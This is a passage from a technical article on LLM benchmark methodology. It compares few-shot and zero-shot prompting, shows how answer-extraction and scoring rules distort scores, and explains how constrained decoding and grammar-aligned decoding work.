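In another test, adding the list of allowed labels to the instructions raised accuracy about as much as five examples did for most of the models, and adding examples as well helped very little. For two OpenAI models, the list alone made every output readable. But Dwivedi and Soni named all four news categories in their prompt and asked for nothing else, and a single example still raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 by 0.34.

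*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports an early result from Google consistent with the idea that examples help less once the prompt lists the options. The paper introduced FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model and one of the first to be instruction-tuned. Adding up to 16 examples improved FLAN's scores on every group of tasks, with the largest gains where the range of possible outputs was large or complex, as in translation, answering questions from memory and turning structured data into text. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples clarified the output format. FLAN's classification prompts already listed the options, so examples had less to add there. But tasks with complex outputs also leave more to learn about the task itself, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of clarifying the format.

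*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used nonsense labels to isolate the effect of the set of allowed answers. The task was to decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fits a dog or a cat. The eight examples used the labels "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", which had no connection to the animal. These examples in effect replaced the models' whole answer vocabulary. Four base models gave the five words 42% to 67% of the total probability for the next answer, and "dog" less than 0.2%.

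Real labels can have a similar effect if the examples don't cover all of them. When all eight examples had the label "cat", six base models of up to eight billion parameters preferred "dog" for at most 12% of the dog descriptions, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with one "dog" among the eight examples and zero with none. Liu also found that in Llama 3.2 1B, the right answer was still dominant halfway through the model and stopped being dominant only in the later layers. The examples seem to have changed which word the model produced without removing its ability to tell dogs from cats.

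These are small models and very easy tasks. Instruction-tuned models showed the same weakness when Liu left out their usual chat formatting, but including it shrank the gap for Llama 3.2 3B to 18 points. The effect could still explain some of the losses that Dwivedi and Soni found with one to three examples.

### Style and length

In free text, style can affect scores much as format does. Long and colleagues scored summaries of chat conversations by how much wording they shared with a reference summary. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct scored 26.4 zero-shot and 32.3 with five examples. When the researchers rewrote the example summaries in formal language without changing their meaning, the score fell to 27.6. Most of the gain had come from matching the casual wording of the references.

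For mathematics, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, separated the look of step-by-step reasoning from its correctness. One of their examples asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42 and then subtracts 35. The invalid version computes 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, and then subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere in the question to reach the correct answer, 39. They gave text-davinci-002 several kinds of working on 800 GSM8K questions:

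| Working shown in the examples | GSM8K accuracy in % |
|---|---|
| None, only final answers | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps about the right problem | 39.5 |
| Steps in a scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Steps about unrelated numbers and things | 11.0 |

Examples with invalid steps still produced almost three-quarters of the gain that valid steps produced over examples with no working. When the model answered correctly after seeing the invalid steps, its own steps were nearly always valid, so it had not copied the faulty logic. It must have been able to do the arithmetic already and needed the examples to get it to write out relevant steps in the right order.

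Valid steps still helped. The model answered 134 questions correctly only with valid steps, and 62 only with invalid ones. The difference is nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Reasoning models write out their steps without being shown examples, but examples can change how many steps they write. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, gave five worked solutions to smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, many of the correct responses then had about 100 tokens of reasoning, close to the length of the examples. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model's average number of reflections, such as "Wait", fell from 414 per problem to fewer than three. The paper also reports large accuracy gains, but they are hard to trust because some of the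 zero-shot scores are implausibly low, including 5.7% on GSM8K for the smallest model.

Shorter reasoning takes less compute, but it could hurt a model that needs long reasoning to solve a problem. This may be one reason DeepSeek advises against examples, although DeepSeek did not test this explanation.

### Learning the task from examples

To test whether examples can teach a task, researchers need one that models can't already do. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the rules of arithmetic. Under one rule, the model must reverse the digits of each number, add the reversed numbers, and reverse the digits of the result. For example, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, so the answer is 223. Other rules add a fixed number to every result or swap the meanings of the symbols. The researchers used nine kinds of rule and five test sets of 405 questions.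 They also ran the tests with the rule stated in words.

| Accuracy in % | No examples | 8 examples | 512 examples | Rule stated, no examples | Rule stated, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 43.1 | 39.7 |

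GPT-5 gained 53 points from eight examples, and answer format can't explain the gain. With no examples, it scored almost exactly what ordinary arithmetic would, which happens to give the right answer to about 20% of the questions. The scoring program was evidently parsing GPT-5's answers correctly, and those answers followed the usual rules of arithmetic.

For every model except GPT-5, stating the rule worked better than giving 512 examples without it. Once the prompt stated the rule, examples added 13 points for GPT-5 and much less for most of the others. The test shows that current models can learn a new task from examples, but it favours examples more than most tests do, because the zero-shot prompt does not reveal the rule.

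Many-shot studies, which put dozens to thousands of examples in the prompt, provide evidence from more ordinary tasks. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B improved sharply on GSM8K and ARC with a few examples and then levelled off, as one would expect if the examples mainly showed what kind of answer to give. But on Banking77, where a model must sort customer questions into 77 categories, Llama 3.1 8B kept improving up to about 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. One example per category already shows every allowed answer and its format, so the later gains probably came from learning the boundaries between categories.

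Worked solutions can also keep helping long after the format is clear. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the geometry part of MATH rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128. This 6.9-point gain is slightly larger than the margin of error, which is about 5.8 points for two independent runs on the test's 479 questions. Sixteen solutions should be more than enough to show the answer format. The model also used 24% fewer thinking tokens with 128 solutions, which suggests that it had picked up some of the methods, or at least a more direct style.

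Adding more worked solutions steadily helped the reasoning models, but it had unstable effects on the others and sometimes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score. Chung and colleagues also found that choosing solutions to the questions most similar to the one being asked helped on Banking77 but hurt in mathematics, where similarly worded questions can require different methods.

### What should remain once software enforces the format

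These accounts make different predictions about what happens when software enforces the format and the rest of the prompt stays the same:

| If examples mainly convey | Their benefit under an enforced format should |
|---|---|
| The answer format | Vanish |
| The allowed answers | Shrink if the software permits only those answers, and remain if it permits any text in the right place |
| The style and length of reasoning | Remain if the model can reason freely before it answers |
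| How to do the task | Remain, especially where the instructions leave the task unclear |

Allowing only certain answers should shrink the benefit of examples but not remove it, because blocking other answers does not tell the model what the options are. Suppose a model reads an article about a new phone and gives "Tech" a probability of 0.5, "Business" 0.2 and "Science/Technology" 0.1. If only the official category names are allowed, the software blocks "Tech" and the model answers "Business", although it had classified the article correctly. An example with the label "Science/Technology" could shift the probability of "Tech" to the official name. Wei, Bosma and colleagues listed the options in FLAN's prompts for a similar reason, because different ways of saying "yes" can split the probability of that answer.

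Min and colleagues' experiment supports this prediction. They used log-likelihood scoring, so the program compared only the allowed labels even when the prompt had no examples. Examples still raised most scores, and with the direct method, scores were 5 to 16 points higher when the examples showed the allowed labels instead of random English words. The format this paper describes is different from the one that constrained decoding enforces, though people often cite the paper as evidence that examples teach only format. Its results suggest that examples would keep some of their value under constrained decoding, at least for base models whose prompts contain no instructions. Long and colleagues' results suggest that examples would keep much less of their value for an instruction-tuned model with the options in its prompt.

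Enforcing the format also wouldn't prevent all the harm from examples. Liu measured accuracy by comparing only the probabilities of "dog" and "cat", and it still collapsed when all the examples were labeled "cat". Software that allowed only those two words would not have prevented this.

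## Why a zero-shot score can fall below the model's ability

A model can lose points in a zero-shot run for reasons that have little to do with whether it can solve the problem:

| How a zero-shot run loses points | Example | What can recover them |
|---|---|---|
| The program misses a correct answer | The model gives 6, and the program reads a 12 later in the text | A better extraction rule, a format request or examples |
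| The prompt leaves a convention open | The key has 3.33, and the model gives 10/3 | A stated convention or examples that show it |
| The model answers without reasoning | It gives a number at once for a four-step problem | A request for reasoning or examples with working |
| The output reaches the token limit | The text stops before the final line | A higher limit or examples with short working |
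| A base model continues the text | It writes another question instead of an answer | Examples or log-likelihood scoring |

Examples can help with all of these problems, but each one also has a remedy that involves no examples.

### Correct answers that the program misses

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often standard extraction code correctly extracts a model's final answer. They took 4,482 responses from eight models on 11 tasks, had people identify the final answer in each, and ran the extraction patterns from three testing programs on the same responses. They also trained a model, xFinder, to do the extraction.

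| | Answer extracted correctly | Response marked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| lm-evaluation-harness | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| UltraEval | 39.8% | 70.0% |
| xFinder (8B version) | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The figures for OpenCompass and UltraEval cover only lettered options and mathematics. GPT-4, a strong general-purpose model, extracted the right answer from 69.6% of the responses, which was no better than the best patterns.

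The second column is higher because a failed extraction doesn't change the mark if the answer was wrong anyway. In mathematics, the lm-evaluation-harness patterns extracted 20.9% of the answers correctly, but 58.1% of the marks were right. An extraction error rate therefore tends to overstate the damage to the score.

A poor extraction rule can still lower a score enormously. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 80.3% on GSM8K with the lm-evaluation-harness patterns, 77.0% with OpenCompass's and 2.2% with UltraEval's, although the prompt and settings were the same. The score with xFinder was 80.2%, so the lm-evaluation-harness patterns were almost exactly right here, even though they did so badly on other mathematics tasks. How well a rule works depends on the model, the prompt and the benchmark, so a single error rate for a testing program is a poor guide to the error in any particular score.

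A format request can prevent many of these failures. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared pattern matching with human readers on multiple-choice questions, using eight models of one to eight billion parameters. With a plain zero-shot prompt, pattern matching agreed with the readers on 90.7% of responses. Agreement fell to 84.3% when the prompt asked for reasoning. It rose to 97.9% with a format request, about the same as the 97.3% with examples.

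Newer models mostly follow the requested format, as the high extraction rates in *ABCD* suggest. The main exceptions there were two small DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, whose outputs matched the first and strictest pattern only 73% and 84% of the time. Many of these failures had trivial causes, such as a missing space before the answer.

### Boxed answers in GSM8K

A mismatch between the prompt and the extraction rule can make examples look much more useful than they are. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found this mismatch in two testing programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct. For GSM8K, both took the last number in the output as the answer, but zero-shot prompts often include an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. In one response, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program extracted 12.

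The researchers changed the code to read the number in the box, and zero-shot scores rose substantially, overtaking few-shot scores. This first comparison was uneven because the few-shot scores still came from the old code. But that code probably misread fewer of the few-shot responses, since the examples ended with the answer and encouraged the model to do the same.

The researchers then used the corrected code for both kinds of prompt. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. The zero-shot prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. For the few-shot prompts, they chose eight examples in seven ways, including at random, by similarity to the question and by the complexity of the solution.

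For strong models, zero-shot prompting matched or beat the few-shot prompts in most cases. Changing the number of examples made little difference. On GSM8K, four or six complex examples beat zero-shot for two models, by only about 0.2 points.

When the researchers replaced the standard worked solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model than those tested, scores generally improved somewhat. Six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH, but the new solutions rarely beat zero-shot prompting.

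To find out which part of an example mattered, the researchers replaced the question with "xxx", then the working as well, and finally also the closing phrase "So the answer is". GSM8K scores fell at each step and returned to the original zero-shot level once all three were masked. The paper concludes that examples mainly guide the format of the answer. But this test used the old last-number rule, so it was especially sensitive to where the model put its answer. It shows that examples fixed a format problem, and it doesn't rule out a smaller effect on reasoning.

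A second test is better evidence about reasoning. The researchers replaced half the words in the worked solutions with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. Accuracy barely changed in most settings for Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. A model can't learn a method from scrambled text, so these models evidently didn't need the methods in the examples.

The paper goes further and suggests that strong models largely ignore the examples. It cites low weights on the examples in maps of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. The paper's own error counts are evidence against this. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 92 questions wrong only without examples and 91 only with them. The examples changed the score by a single question, but they changed whether the answer was correct on about 14% of the test. By the formula for paired runs, the margin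 of error on the difference in scores is about two points, so a small benefit or a small loss is still possible.

These counts imply a score of about 86% with either prompt. Pushkin and colleagues' zero-shot score for the same model was only 67.3%. If both teams used the instruction-tuned version, ability can't explain the 19-point gap between the two zero-shot scores. At least some of the gain that Pushkin and colleagues got from adding examples probably came from recovering points that their zero-shot run had lost.

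By contrast, the weaker and older models Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B (an early Alibaba model) gained significantly from examples after the correction. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them, so small size alone doesn't determine whether a model needs examples. The paper reasons that the corrected code had removed the format problem, so the gains must reflect better reasoning. But some of the gain could still come from format, because a weak model may ignore the instruction to box its answer, and code that looks for a box would then miss a correct answer.

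The study covers only mathematics and notes that other kinds of reasoning may differ. Recent models have seen many worked mathematics solutions in training, so they may need examples more for tasks with dataset-specific categories, such as the Amazon reviews.

### Conventions the prompt leaves open

Sometimes the scoring program extracts a correct answer but marks it wrong because the prompt didn't specify a format. If a question asks for the average of 3, 3 and 4, a model could reasonably answer 10/3, 3.33 or 3.3, but exact-match scoring may accept only one of them. If the answer key lists a distance as 2.5 and the question doesn't mention kilometres, a model that answers 2,500 metres gets no credit. Label names cause similar losses, as in Long and colleagues' tests.

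Whether such a loss understates the model's ability depends on whether the convention is part of the task. A rounding rule is unrelated to the ability to calculate an average, and a more flexible comparison could accept all three answers. But the line between a four-star and a five-star review is part of the task, so the scoring code should not be changed to accept a wrong label. In that case, the zero-shot score accurately measures what the model can do with the information in the prompt, but it may be much lower than what the model could achieve with more information.

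An instruction is usually enough to convey a simple convention, such as "round to two decimal places". Examples are more useful when the convention is hard to put into words.

### Answers without reasoning

A zero-shot prompt can also make a model answer too early. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic demonstration. The researchers began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model write the rest. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. One of their benchmarks, MultiArith, is a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems.

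| text-davinci-002, accuracy in % | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with final answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve these extra problems. On GSM8K, the sentence raised the score by 30 points, while eight examples without working raised it by five. Examples with working brought the score eight points above the result for the sentence alone, so they still helped this model.

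The wording of the added sentence made a large difference. On MultiArith, the model scored 57.5% with "Let's think" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", which was about the same as with no added sentence. Reasoning did not help on some tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Kojima and colleagues' method prompts the model twice. The first prompt produces the reasoning, and the second repeats that reasoning and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The program then takes the first number the model writes. Plain zero-shot prompts used similar phrases, and the choice of phrase could change the score by more than 40 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the zero-shot score was 12.7% with a phrase tailored to the answer type and 54.3% with "The answer is". On Coin Flip, which asks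 whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the scores were 12.8% and 53.8%.

Guessing would score about 50% on either task, so the model most likely scored 13% because most of its outputs contained no readable "yes" or "no". The higher scores are close to chance, so they aren't evidence of ability either. With step-by-step reasoning, however, the model reached about 90% on Coin Flip, whichever phrase came at the end.

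Newer models rarely need to be told to reason, but they can still lose points if the prompt requires an immediate answer. The loss may be small on multiple-choice tests. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) told 34 models to respond with only the number of an option. They also let the models reason five times and vote on the answer. Only some models could do this reliably, and for most of those, accuracy rose by less than 3%.

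A token limit can also lower the score by cutting off a response before its final answer. A program that looks for a closing phrase then finds nothing, and the failure shows up in the extraction rate. A program that takes the last number in the text extracts an intermediate result and records an ordinary wrong answer. The extraction rate then looks perfect, and only a count of the outputs that hit the limit would reveal the problem. Few-shot examples with short solutions can lower that count, since models may imitate their length, as they did in Ge and colleagues' tests. A few-shot gain under a tight limit may therefore come partly from shorter answers.

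### Examples from another subject

Kojima and colleagues also tested whether examples need to match the subject of the benchmark. They used worked examples from CommonsenseQA for two sets of mathematics problems, AQUA-RAT and MultiArith. AQUA-RAT is multiple choice, like CommonsenseQA, while MultiArith requires a number.

| text-davinci-002, accuracy in % | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22.4 | 17.7 |
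| Worked examples from CommonsenseQA | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Worked examples suited to the task | 39.0 | 88.2 |

On AQUA-RAT, the commonsense examples produced 57% of the gain that suitable examples did, but on MultiArith they produced only 13%. Kojima and colleagues took this as support for Min and colleagues' view that models use examples mainly to infer the format.

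The evidence is weaker than it looks. The two gains were almost equal in absolute terms, at 9.5 and 9.3 points. The commonsense examples also contained reasoning, so they may have helped just by getting the model to reason. On AQUA-RAT, they did about as well as "Let's think step by step", which contains nothing about multiple choice. The MultiArith result is more informative, because the model scored 52 points lower with commonsense examples than with that sentence and no examples. Examples in the wrong format seem to have kept the model from using an ability it had.

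### Base models and first tokens

A base model may never answer a zero-shot prompt. Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable next token as the model's answer. Mistral Nemo Base scored 22% on the harder part of ARC and 23% on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four options. Its instruction-tuned version scored 71% and 57%. Instruction tuning is unlikely to have taught the model that much science, so the base model's scores were probably well below its ability.

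Five other models, most of them instruction-tuned, had almost exactly the same scores as Mistral Nemo Base on all six benchmarks. The program probably recorded the same option for every question, because models from five developers would be unlikely to match so closely if each were guessing independently. One possible cause is the prompt, which gave "1" as a sample response. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, but these scores can't measure what the models knew.

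Comparing only the probabilities of the listed options avoids the problem for base models. For instruction-tuned models, it can create a new one. They often begin with "Sure" or a restatement of the question, and the letter that ranks highest as the first token may differ from the answer they go on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens on MMLU, with a zero-shot prompt that asked for a single letter:

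| Zero-shot MMLU, in % | First token and written answer differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

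Every model scored lower under first-token scoring. The losses in accuracy were much smaller than the mismatch rates, because at most one of two different answers can be right and often neither is. Llama 2 7B Chat's two answers differed on half of the questions, but its accuracy fell by only six points.

Written answers scored lower than the first-token method in one subject, MMLU's "moral scenarios". Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question there, so its written answers scored zero, while the first-token method could still give credit when the model ranked the correct letter highest. Which score better reflects the model's ability depends on whether a refusal should count as a wrong answer.

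Reading the written answers takes more work. On a separate set of survey questions, simple string matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of responses, so Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 99%. But when they shuffled the options in these questions, most models' written answers stayed more consistent than their first-token answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the question. The exception was a Mistral model for which the two methods were about equally robust, because its first tokens matched its written answers.

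These models are old, but the mismatch also appears in Molfese and colleagues' later tests. With a plain zero-shot prompt, the first-token choice matched the answer human readers found in the full response in 74.7% of cases. Agreement rose to 90.4% with examples and 94.1% with a format request. This helps explain why Hugging Face found almost no difference between the two methods for LLaMA-65B, since that test used five examples, which would have made an answer letter the likely next token.

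### Undeserved points, and examples that mislead

A more lenient extraction rule recovers correct answers, but it can also give credit for wrong ones. Kojima and colleagues quote a response to a question about getting in shape that concludes, "the answer is B, C, and D". The correct option was B, and their rule takes the first capital letter, so it would count this response as correct even though the model chose three options.

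The standard code for MMLU-Pro has a similar weakness. If two stricter patterns fail, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the response. In a response that ends "I am not sure", it would read the pronoun as option I. If there is no such letter, it picks an option at random.

Replacing an unmatched output with a random pick can hide a loss and add undeserved points. For one of the DeepSeek models in *ABCD*, 17% of outputs matched none of the first three patterns. If a program had replaced these with random picks among ten options, they would have contributed about 1.7 points to the score. If the model had solved 80% of those questions, they should have contributed almost 14 points. *ABCD* avoided most of this problem by comparing the last sentence of the output with the text of each option.

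Few-shot prompts can also understate a model's ability. Lambert notes that models often fail to follow the format of the examples, and that evaluators mark these responses wrong. The AG News parser missed more of Llama 3.3 70B's labels when the prompt contained examples. The answer-only examples in *DEEPSEA* may have led models to skip their reasoning.

Even an example with no content can change a model's answers. For some survey questions, Wang and colleagues included a template with the placeholders "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C". Judged by its first token, Llama 2 70B Chat chose C about 85% of the time with this template, compared with 32% with only an instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

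Examples can also push a score above the model's ability. *ABCD* used a test of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" one. When the correct option was in the same position in all five examples and every test question, some models scored above 95%, and none of the 13 averaged below 40%. Some explicitly based their reasoning on the answers in the examples. When the positions were random, all the models scored about 25%. The models could get the high scores without any knowledge by following the pattern in the examples, which a zero-shot prompt would not have contained.

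## How constrained decoding works

Format requests, examples and better extraction rules all leave the model free to answer in an unexpected form. Constrained decoding removes that freedom.

### From a format to a list of allowed tokens

An evaluator first writes the format in a machine-readable notation. For a letter or a number, a regular expression is enough. In *Say What You Mean*, an article from Dottxt, Kurt describes the method as "running our response parser as a generator", because the pattern that would have found the answer in the finished output now restricts what the model can generate. For JSON, the usual notation is a JSON schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each one takes. A third option is a grammar, a set of rules for building text out of smaller parts.

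The software then compiles the format into an automaton, which tracks how much of the format the output has completed. The simplest kind is a finite automaton. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states and Σ is the alphabet. The function δ takes a state and a character and gives the next state. The automaton starts in state q₀, and the output may end only when the automaton is in a state in F.

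A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would need a new state for each level. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives this as the reason the company converts schemas into context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. Most benchmark answers are simple enough for a finite automaton.

Suppose the required format is "ANSWER:" followed by a space and a letter from A to D, as in the MMLU test from Inspect Evals:

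| Output so far | Some allowed tokens | Some blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "ANSWER", "ANS", "A" | "The", "Answer", "C" |
| ANSWER: | " A", " C", a single space | " E", " Cassiopeia" |
| ANSWER: C | The end-of-text token | ".", "assiopeia" |

A model's vocabulary can contain more than 200,000 tokens, so checking all of them at every step could be slow. Willard and Louf's *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper behind the open-source library Outlines, describes a way to do the checking in advance. Their program goes through the vocabulary once, finds every state in which each token is allowed, and stores a list of allowed tokens for each state.

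Generation then repeats the same steps until the output ends:

1. The software looks up or computes the allowed tokens for the current state.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
4. The decoder picks a token from what remains, and the automaton moves to its next state.

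Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the third step as a formula. With the prompt left out for brevity, it is

**p_C(s_t) = p(s_t) · 1[s_t allowed] / Z_t**

Here s_t is the token at step t, and p(s_t) is the probability the model gives it after the prompt and the output so far. The indicator 1[s_t allowed] is 1 if the format C permits the token at this step and 0 otherwise. Z_t is the total probability the model gives to all allowed tokens, and p_C(s_t) is the token's probability under the constraint.

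Suppose the duck problem from GSM8K came with four lettered options, C was correct, and the format allowed only a letter. Then Z is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.45.

| First token (invented figures) | Model's probability | With only letters allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.55 | 0 |
| "B" | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| "C" | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| "A" | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| "D" | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The most probable answer is now B, and the ratio of its probability to C's is still four to three. Without the constraint, the model might have chosen "The", continued with "The ducks lay 16 eggs", and worked through the problem to reach C. The constraint guaranteed a readable answer but prevented the model from reasoning first.

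### Why blocking tokens distorts probabilities

The software allows any token after which a valid output is still possible, even if the model would hardly ever have completed one. Suppose that a format allows two first tokens, x with probability 0.6 and y with probability 0.4. Without a constraint, the model would reach a valid ending only 10% of the time after x, but always after y. Both tokens are allowed, so constrained decoding picks x 60% of the time and then forces a valid ending. If the model instead wrote freely and the evaluator kept only the valid outputs, the share starting with x would be

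0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 13%

The difference comes from the rescaling. Applying the formula at every step gives the probability of a whole valid output Y with T tokens:

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Keeping only valid outputs would divide the probability of each one by their total probability, 0.46 in this example. Blocking invalid tokens instead divides each output's probability by a product that depends on its path: the total probability of the valid tokens at each step, multiplied together. This product is 1 for the output that starts with y. If x has a single valid ending, with probability 0.1, the product is 0.1, and dividing by it raises the output's probability from 0.06 to 0.6. Blocking therefore raises probability by the largest factor for outputs where the model assigned the least probability to following the format.

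Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. The model would then pick x every time, although the valid output starting with y is almost seven times as probable.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found that constrained decoding greatly distorted a model's output in a deliberately awkward case. They asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, for a string of zeros and ones that ended with a 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. When they enforced a grammar that accepted only "00000" and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share of outputs ending with a 1 fell to 30%. This happened because whenever the model began with a 0, the grammar forced it to write four more zeros.

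The prompt did not mention the grammar, so nothing in it made the model less likely to start with a 0. A prompt that describes the format or shows it in examples should bring the Z factors closer to 1 and reduce the distortion.

Blocking can still be better than no constraint, even when it distorts the distribution. If the correct output starts with y, the model produces it 40% of the time with or without blocking. If it starts with x, blocking raises its probability from 6% to 60%. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the format, blocking can't lower that answer's probability, because it divides the probability by a number no greater than one. They count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Their proof also doesn't cover constraints that change the reasoning, so it doesn't rule out the loss in the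 duck example.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call the attempt to remove this distortion grammar-aligned decoding. It aims to match the distribution an evaluator would get from rejection sampling, which means letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid output. Rejection sampling takes about two attempts per valid output in the example with x and y, but about a thousand if the model follows the format only once in a thousand times.

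To reach the same distribution one token at a time, the decoder has to weight each token by its chance of leading to a valid output:

p(s_t | valid) ∝ p(s_t) × c(s_t)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and c(s_t) is the probability that the model would end with a valid output if it generated without constraints after the token s_t. Park and colleagues call this probability expected future grammaticality. In the example, c is 0.1 for x and 1 for y. Ordinary constrained decoding in effect rounds every nonzero c up to 1.

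Computing c exactly is infeasible for a language model because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c by repeated sampling. It starts as ordinary constrained decoding. After each output, it calculates how much probability the model gave to blocked tokens while generating it, and lowers its estimates of c to match. Drawing "00000", for instance, provides evidence that starting with 0 rarely leads to a valid string. The estimates provably converge to the right values, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that they can take thousands of samples to start converging.

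Later methods give up some precision for speed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) accepts some distortion in exchange for much less computation. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) trains a small model, SHIM, to predict c from the next token and the state that the decoding software already tracks. SHIM is trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, each labeled as valid or invalid. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, the best versions of SHIM came four to five times closer to the target distribution than ordinary blocking. They took at most 1.25 times as long as blocking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

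These figures measure how faithfully a method reproduces the model's own valid outputs, not how accurate the answers are. Suppose a question asks for the average of 3, 3 and 4, and the format requires a whole number. A model that can calculate this will usually write "3" and then a decimal point, so most of its unconstrained outputs are invalid. The few whole numbers could well be mistakes, such as 4, and grammar-aligned decoding would favour those mistakes. Ordinary blocking would prevent the decimal point and leave "3", the correctly rounded answer.

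### Where the constraint applies

An evaluator can enforce the format on the whole output, on only the answer that follows unconstrained reasoning, or on a second pass that rewrites a finished response.

| Constraint applies to | Reasoning | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The whole output | Has to fit the format, for example as a text field in JSON | The format leaves too little room for it, or none |
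| The answer after free reasoning | Unrestricted | The constraint starts too early |
| A second pass | Unrestricted | The second pass changes the answer |

When the constraint covers the whole output, the order of the fields matters. OpenAI's announcement includes a schema for asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, with a field for reasoning steps before the answer field. If the answer came first, the model would have to generate it before writing any reasoning.

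Even a loose pattern for the reasoning can exclude something useful. For a task of joining the last letters of four names, Kurt's pattern allowed up to 250 characters of reasoning, mostly letters, digits, spaces and basic punctuation. This is enough for spelling out letters, but the pattern doesn't allow plus or equals signs, so it would block most of the usual working for arithmetic.

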